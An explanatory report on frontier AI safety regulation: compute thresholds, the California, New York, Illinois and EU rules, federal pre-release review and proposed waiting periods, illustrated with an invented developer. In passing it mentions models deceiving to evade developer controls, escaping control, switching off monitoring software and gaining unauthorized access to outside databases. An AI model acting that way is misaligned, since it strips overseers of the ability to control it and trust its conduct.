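# Frontier AI safety regulation: its effects on the pace of scaling, on innovation and on technical work

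## What is being decided, and the background to it

Frontier AI safety regulation means binding safety rules for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and New York already have such rules, which mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they do about them. Legislators are now considering stronger measures, such as mandatory testing by outsiders, a government power to block releases, or a limit on how soon a company may use one model to build the next. Supporters think competing companies will not take enough care unless the law requires it of all of them. Opponents think such laws will hold back a valuable technology, protect the largest companies from new rivals and let China catch up. The effects depend largely on the rule, since "regulation" can mean anything from making a company publish a document to stopping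 a training run.

### Frontier models and scaling

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The list of frontier models changes constantly. Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. The same model can write software, help with scientific research and operate other programs, so legislators cannot regulate it by its use, as they would a medical device.

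Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computation, data and money for training and experiments. A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text slightly better, repeating this over trillions of pieces. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Doubling both numbers quadruples the compute to 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

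The extra spending improves models fairly predictably. Researchers who compared many training runs found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that these laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and he expected a year or two more of them to produce extremely powerful systems. But the curve describes average error and can't be used to predict which particular abilities will appear as compute grows. Much of the case for testing is that a company can budget for a better model without knowing what it will be able to do.

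### Why the law counts operations

Regulators would like to single out dangerous models, but nobody can measure danger directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A compute threshold concerns only the size of the training run. Compute is the crudest of these measures but the easiest to take, and a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test.

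*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run and because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every later adjustment. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26, and the California and New York laws use the same number. The larger of the two example models above would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

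However, more models pass a fixed threshold over time, so a rule written for a handful of companies could end up covering many. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025 and projected that 239 would exceed the higher American threshold by 2030.

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing work of running a finished model. A capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers, which would put the second model below both thresholds. European officials can designate a smaller model as risky case by case, but the California and New York laws have no equivalent provision.

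Compute is still a defensible choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A compute threshold works fairly well for deciding which developers to examine, but it is a poor predictor of what the examination will find.

### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is technical work that aims to make models more able, such as inventing a better training method or getting a model to finish a week-long programming job unaided. Safety work aims to understand, test, secure or constrain models. Examples include checking whether a model will switch off the software monitoring it and protecting a model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft.

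Safety research and capabilities research have different aims, but their methods overlap a good deal. Both need strong models and plenty of compute, and one result can serve both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, would be as useful to people patching those holes as to someone breaking in through them. If a law limits compute only for capabilities work, someone therefore has to decide which experiments those are. A limit on all research compute would avoid that problem but would also reduce the compute available to safety researchers.

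### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company finishes a model and asks outside experts whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. After a month, the results are inconclusive. The model contains a great deal of biological knowledge and refused most of the dangerous requests, but nobody can say whether a determined person could get around the refusals.

One position is that a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is harmful, with courts or regulators stepping in if something goes wrong. The other, called "safety-first", is that a company may not train a model further, use it or release it until someone shows that it meets stated safety conditions.

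The two positions agree when the tests give a clear answer. They disagree when the evidence is thin, as it often is for models whose abilities surprise their own makers. The first position's typical mistake is to allow the release of some dangerous models, and the second's is to hold back some harmless ones. The harm from releasing a dangerous model depends partly on whether anyone can undo the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Holding back a harmless model also harms people, though they are harder to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

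Actual proposals tend to mix the two. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 seems to put safety first by requiring outside testing for models above a compute threshold, but the government could block a model only after finding unacceptable risk, so a model with unclear test results could apparently still go on sale. Amodei's own comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration implies the opposite rule, since an aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the standard before it carries passengers. It is therefore worth checking how a bill treats unclear results.

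### From a pause letter to the companies' own request

The hold-back position reached a wide audience in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Experts were to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause.

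Governments took milder steps, such as Biden's executive order and an international safety summit in Britain. Not all of the industry opposed regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's history and comparison of these laws, reports that OpenAI openly favored licensing for powerful models in 2023.

California then came close to passing a much tougher law, State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that developers of these models would have had to run safety tests, and that the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. Companies would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon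 Valley* (2024). The bill would also have put duties on firms that supply computing power and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave as his main objection that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting.

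The law should cover more small models if they can be just as dangerous, but fewer uses of large models if the harmless ones deserve no scrutiny. Both complaints are fair criticisms of a threshold based on cost and compute, but neither is an argument against regulating at all. Newsom did not make that argument, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator, which relies on disclosure.

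Federal policy had meanwhile reversed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, and in January 2025 *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order, directed agencies to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American AI dominance. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December, the White House issued *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The stated reason was that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

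This settlement was disturbed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability and the White House began to consider government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe", which is almost word for word the hold-back position. However, the order that followed in June was voluntary.

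By then the companies themselves were asking for rules. Within five weeks that summer, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single American-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. On September 12 Amodei called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of capability growth without a halt. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. On November 30 Amodei proposed principles for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable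 superintelligence may become relative to people. The campaign had produced no new laws by December 2, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, unlike the 2023 letter, which called for one.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the companies' request. They know more than anyone about their unreleased models, and businesses seldom ask for limits on themselves, but they would also be the best able to cope with those limits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb fixed costs that would put the makers of small custom models out of business. In September he had dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic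 has since slowed down a little, putting off training its next model for six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. A costly delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good.

A simpler reason to want a law is that a lab loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. An American statute could deal with domestic competition but could not bind a Chinese developer.

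### The questions a judge has to answer

Someone who has to judge a particular rule needs answers to five questions:

1. What does it require, of whom, and who checks?
2. Would it slow scaling, and by how much?
3. Would slower scaling make AI safer?
4. What would it cost, in money and in lost innovation?
5. What would it do to the jobs and skills of the engineers and researchers who build and test these systems?

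Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a law obliges a developer to publish a safety framework that it already publishes. Compliance costs little because the lawyers spend only a few days on it and training continues as before. This is close to what has happened in the American states, where CSIS found that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the heaviest ones failed. Low compliance costs under those laws are therefore poor evidence of what a stricter law would cost, and poor evidence that the public is any safer.

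A more expensive rule also doesn't necessarily cause a longer delay. A $20 million audit would barely delay a company that spends billions on training, but it could put a start-up out of business. Requiring developers to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor involves little paperwork, but it might delay a leading developer far more than the audit would.

Slowing scaling does not guarantee safety. If researchers have nothing useful to do with six extra months, the same danger arrives six months later. If a rival not covered by the law keeps scaling, it may create that danger without any delay. Some measures, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, could reduce risk with little effect on the pace of scaling.

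The effect on technical workers needs to be considered separately because some may lose work even if total employment rises. A law that requires outside audits creates work for people who test models, while a cap on research compute may leave a specialist in large training runs with less of the work they spent ten years learning. Whether that specialist could move into testing depends on how much of their skill carries over.

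## What each kind of rule requires of a developer

The mildest frontier AI rule requires a company to publish a document, and the strictest could stop it from starting a training run. To compare the rules in between, this section uses an invented company, Larch, which sells AI models in the United States and Europe and took in $2 billion last year. Larch has just finished training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. After a month of tests, it still does not know whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. What Larch must do next depends on which rules cover it, which in turn depends on what legislators chose to regulate.

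### Models, uses or companies

Some rules apply to a model because of how much compute went into it, regardless of how people later use it. Such a rule can take effect before the model has any users, which matters if the danger is that someone steals the weights or that the model evades its developer's control inside the company. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Critics made the same criticism of SB 1047, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of state bills (2025).

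Other rules apply to uses, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays, and they bind whoever puts a model to that use. This works well when the harm depends on the setting, and it was part of what Newsom wanted. It does little about Larch's virus problem, because someone who wants to make a virus won't declare that purpose and has the same access to a chatbot as a biology student. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models.

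A legislature can also regulate the company as a whole. The rules can then cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company secures its computers and what its staff do with unreleased systems. Rules that apply only above a certain revenue exempt small firms, usually on purpose. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still count as small.

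The American states combine a test of the model with a test of the company. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

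Under California's Act, fine-tuning and other later training count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can cross that threshold months after its main training run has ended. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The start-up with $5 billion and no customers would have to publish a basic report on its model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

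Larch is over every one of these lines.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company decides what to write on each topic, so Larch picks its own tests and its own definition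 of a dangerous result.

Larch must also publish a transparency report, no later than the day it releases the model, that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It would have to disclose that the virus tests were inconclusive, although it could redact details that might endanger the public. It could then release the model the same day, and no California official has the power to prevent that.

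The stronger part of the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose Larch's framework forbids releasing a model until testers have ruled out that it gives amateurs meaningful help. Releasing the model now would break the law, and the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. If the framework only requires senior managers to consider the test results, the same release is legal once they have done so. The law is therefore as strict as the framework the company writes, and a cautious lawyer would advise Larch to promise little. Larch may also loosen the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

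Larch takes in $2 billion a year, so the $1 million fine equals less than five hours of revenue. The company might worry more about a public lawsuit.

The incident reporting rule covers fewer events than its name suggests. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a thief who copied Larch's weights and kept them quietly would probably not trigger a report. Loss of control of a model must meet a similar condition. Deception by a model counts even if no one is injured, provided the model was trying to get around its developer's controls outside of testing and the episode materially raised catastrophic risk.

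In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have since gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Many such break-ins would also fall outside the definition. The guide lists better information about serious incidents among the things California still needs.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than it is now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million.

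New York kept some differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the office will also receive developers' safety reports, which the original bill would have sent to the Attorney General. The power to write rules could matter more than anything now in the statute, because the office could tighten some requirements without another legislative vote.

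The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers than the California and New York laws do. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with those laws because all of them generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. But under the Act, the developer of a model above 10^25 operations must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also reduce any Europe-wide risks, regardless of what it has promised to do.

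The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which the American states can't do. It can fine a company that refuses, and for Larch the maximum fine would be about $60 million. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
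| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
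| Who seeks or imposes fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

Some people support disclosure laws on their merits, not as a compromise. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may act too late, and that a law that produces evidence about the risks helps with both problems. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the evidence being reliable, and under SB 53 nearly all of it comes from the companies.

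### Audits of a company's own promises

Illinois dealt with that weakness first. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act follows the template that California and New York share (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028.

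The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that one chamber sent to the other, sets out rules for the audit. Larch and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Larch pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though Larch may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The report must describe whether Larch has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Larch then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

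Suppose Larch's framework promises five virus tests with outside biologists, and the auditor finds records of only three. The auditor must report the shortfall, and the Attorney General may have a case. If Larch ran all five, the auditor has no violation to report, even if five tests were far too few to settle whether the model is dangerous. This kind of audit can detect broken promises, but not weak promises or dangers that nobody thought to include in the framework.

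The audit also comes late. Larch could release its model in February and sell it for months before hearing from the auditor the following winter.

One clause in the engrossed text resembles a license requirement, but it does not provide for refusing a company because its model is dangerous. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

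### Tests on a fixed schedule

An auditor compares a company's conduct with its documents, whereas an evaluator examines the model. A Massachusetts bill would require both annual audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months. This would demand much more of Larch than Illinois does, because outside specialists would investigate the virus question independently of what Larch had written in its framework.

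Testing on a schedule has advantages over a single test at release. A model that passed in January may be riskier by May because the company has trained it further or outsiders have found new ways around its refusals. Regular evaluations can also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. But if Larch released a model the day after an evaluation, customers could use it for almost four months before the next one, unless the law also required a test at release. An evaluation also can't stop anything by itself, so a testing law needs a clause that gives someone the power to act on a bad result.

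Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Massachusetts lawmakers were seeking the strictest state-level AI safeguards in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over evaluations.

The proposal may well fail for reasons unrelated to AI, because it is one section of a large economic development bill. Mendelsohn (2026) follows the bill's progress in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House passed its version by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, without any frontier AI provisions. The Senate passed a version with them on July 24. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two since July 30 and had not finished by December 3. The bill dies unless both chambers pass an agreed text by January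 5, 2027.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act also relies on recurring audits and risk evaluations, but it is still only a bill, and there are competing proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act, and a plan from OpenAI for Congress to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

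Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the odds that some bill will pass, but the president might not sign it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two professors of public policy who disagree. Steven Cohen of Columbia expects the administration to veto anything Congress enacts. Shobita Parthasarathy of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them and may cooperate.

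### Government access and approval before release

All the American rules so far let companies decide whether to release a model. In the summer of 2026, the federal government took away some of their control over that decision without a new statute.

The executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On paper, Larch could have declined to provide this access.

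On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and Congress did not design them to test whether an AI model is safe. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

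The two cases differ in law. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department and risked severe penalties if it defied export controls, while OpenAI received a request. But a company that has just watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse, and officials can benefit from that without threatening anyone.

Larch would find this the hardest of the existing systems to plan for. Under SB 53 it can work out its obligations from the statute, but here it would need to know which models the officials care about, what they test for, and how they would treat an inconclusive result. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. Officials can stop a model faster this way than under any state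 law, and the developer has less chance to prepare or object.

A statute could give the government the same power while giving developers more warning. Amodei's November principles would require testing by government agencies, or by outside organizations those agencies license, for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants to guard against arbitrary and secret decisions.

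Larch's inconclusive virus test would therefore probably not delay a release, though it would under a safety-first rule. People call both systems "mandatory testing".

### Limits on development itself

A rule about releases doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Larch could leave its new model unreleased and put thousands of copies to work on designing the next one. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of the risks they have found in it, normally every three months, but the law does not limit that use.

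Amodei's principles would. Amodei describes them as an early outline for legislation, and Stanton sets out the details:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing would be mandatory, and the power to block would extend to training and internal use as well as to commercial release.
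- Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, would examine each company's safety practices.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
- Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period during which developers could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version voluntarily. Under a 14-day rule, if Larch finished its model on March 1, its engineers could not use it to write training code for the successor until March 15. In the meantime, Larch could presumably sell the model or use it to answer customers' emails.

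No agreed measure exists for deciding when a model's capabilities are "significantly greater". The ban on helping future models is also hard to apply. Suppose Larch's security team asks the new model to look for bugs in the company's training computers. That protects the weights, but it probably also makes the next training run go more smoothly. To check, an inspector would need to see what staff had asked the model to do, which nobody outside the company normally can. Embedded evaluators could see it, and without someone in that position, a waiting period would depend heavily on trust.

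Under the principle about the whole industry, unlike anything lower on the scale, Larch could publish its framework, pass its audit and satisfy every evaluator, and still have to slow down because the industry as a whole was moving too fast. One way to slow the industry is a research compute cap, which limits the compute that each company may spend on AI research and training. Amodei's principle, as Stanton reports it, specifies neither a rate nor a method, so nobody can yet say what it would require of Larch. The next section covers how much delay such limits would cause.

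No American law contains a waiting period or a limit on the pace of capabilities.

### Telling a duty from a promise

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the labs signed on September 29, is hard to place on this scale because the measures it covers are strict relative to its legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

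The accord ranks beside the Illinois law or slightly above it in subject matter, and its audit deadline comes a year earlier. But its commitments are voluntary, so it binds developers less than SB 53 does, and Larch, which didn't sign, has no obligations under it. The companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing what standards to audit against.

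The quickest way to tell whether a document creates a duty is to check whether anyone can punish a breach. Under SB 53's penalty clause, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million if it fails to follow its own framework. A text with no such clause is probably a promise, however firm the language. The verbs also help, though a single statute can mix binding and optional ones. Under SB 53, a developer "shall" publish a transparency report, and is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in doing so.

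The Illinois audit requirement became law in July 2026, but no company has to undergo an audit before 2028, and the requirement could change before then. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and Illinois also allow for companies to follow equivalent federal rules instead of parts of the state law, though Illinois would accept such rules only if they too required independent audits.

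The accord itself provides no penalty, but if a company that signed it copies its commitments into its frontier AI framework, California can fine the company for breaking them. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even outside the framework, so California's Attorney General could sue a large developer that falsely announced it had hired an auditor.

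If Anthropic has described its 14-day wait only in an essay, for example, it can drop the practice without breaking any law, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about having done so. If the wait is in its published framework, Anthropic has to observe it until it publishes a change and the reason for it.

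## Whether a rule would slow scaling, and by how much

The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed would not force developers away from rapid scaling, although people on both sides of the argument tend to assume that safety regulation would. A developer can comply with all three and still use as much compute on its next model as it had planned. Some newer proposals would slow development by anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, but a rule that sounds drastic may have very little effect.

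Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how to carry it out, and that, as a result, opponents attack plans nobody supports and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring.

### What has to change for development to slow down

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule slows AI development only if it reduces one of the inputs or imposes a safeguard that makes the company use its inputs less efficiently. The inputs are compute for training, compute for experiments, and the labor of people and AI agents. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down.

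Publishing a safety framework does not directly slow scaling. Larch, the hypothetical company from the previous section, would lose some of its lawyers' time and perhaps a few weeks of its safety researchers' time, but its chips would keep running. Disclosure could still slow Larch indirectly if it promised in its framework to stop at some warning sign, though Larch would choose what to promise.

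Larsen and Dean propose a more useful kind of disclosure. A developer would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the shares once an independent auditor had checked them. In their made-up example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Publishing such shares wouldn't slow developers down either, but a company that could prove it had slowed down would give its rivals less reason to race, and a later law limiting compute would need the same records.

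### Holding a model back from customers

Most of the public argument is about releases, but when a company delays a model's release to customers, its own researchers can still use the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and that some launches have slipped as a result. The pause does not stop Anthropic from training the next model.

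A blocked release might even speed up research for a while. Suppose Larch divides its compute as in the example above, and a regulator blocks a release, leaving half of the compute that serves customers idle. If Larch moves those chips to research, its research compute rises by about 15%.

Lost revenue, however, would tend to slow scaling. Larch buys chips with revenue and investors' cash, and a company that couldn't sell its best model for a year would struggle to buy as many. A block of 19 days, like the one Anthropic went through in June, is probably too short to have much effect on chip purchases.

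### Holding a model back from research

A waiting period reduces a different input, the help AI gives researchers. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Anthropic's 14-day wait dates from November 30. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the terms, under which the wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and only to its use in capabilities research. In the same essay, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times interpreted the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

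A rule that makes a developer wait to use its newest model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose Larch does research at 3 times its unaided speed with its newest model and at 2.5 times with the previous one. If a rule bars the newest model for half of each development cycle, Larch's average speed is 2.75 times its unaided speed, about 8% slower than if it could use the newest model throughout.

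Each day of waiting delays Larch by a sixth of a day (1 − 2.5/3), so a 60-day wait delays it by 10 days per generation of models. If the newest model instead multiplied research speed by 10, each day of waiting would delay Larch by three quarters of a day, and the 60-day wait would delay it by 45 days. The rule therefore slows Larch more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

Two groups have made proper estimates, both with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the delay to an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and the delay to an AI that can do nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate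 the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of figures are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. Nobody has measured the effect of a waiting period. Lifland's numbers are also medians of very wide distributions.

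Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and calls these assumptions generous. Congress has not passed such a rule, and January is less than a month away. Amodei's version would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which might let a company start using a series of small improvements without waiting, because each would be too small to count. A law could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

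*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed design so far for a rule that delays internal deployment. During training, a developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Before using a checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if a patched model was needed to stop a harmful one.

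Under this design, the developer can keep training the same model while it waits, which is one reason the delay is modest. annawang considered requiring a pause in training as well, but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, then catch up quickly when it ended.

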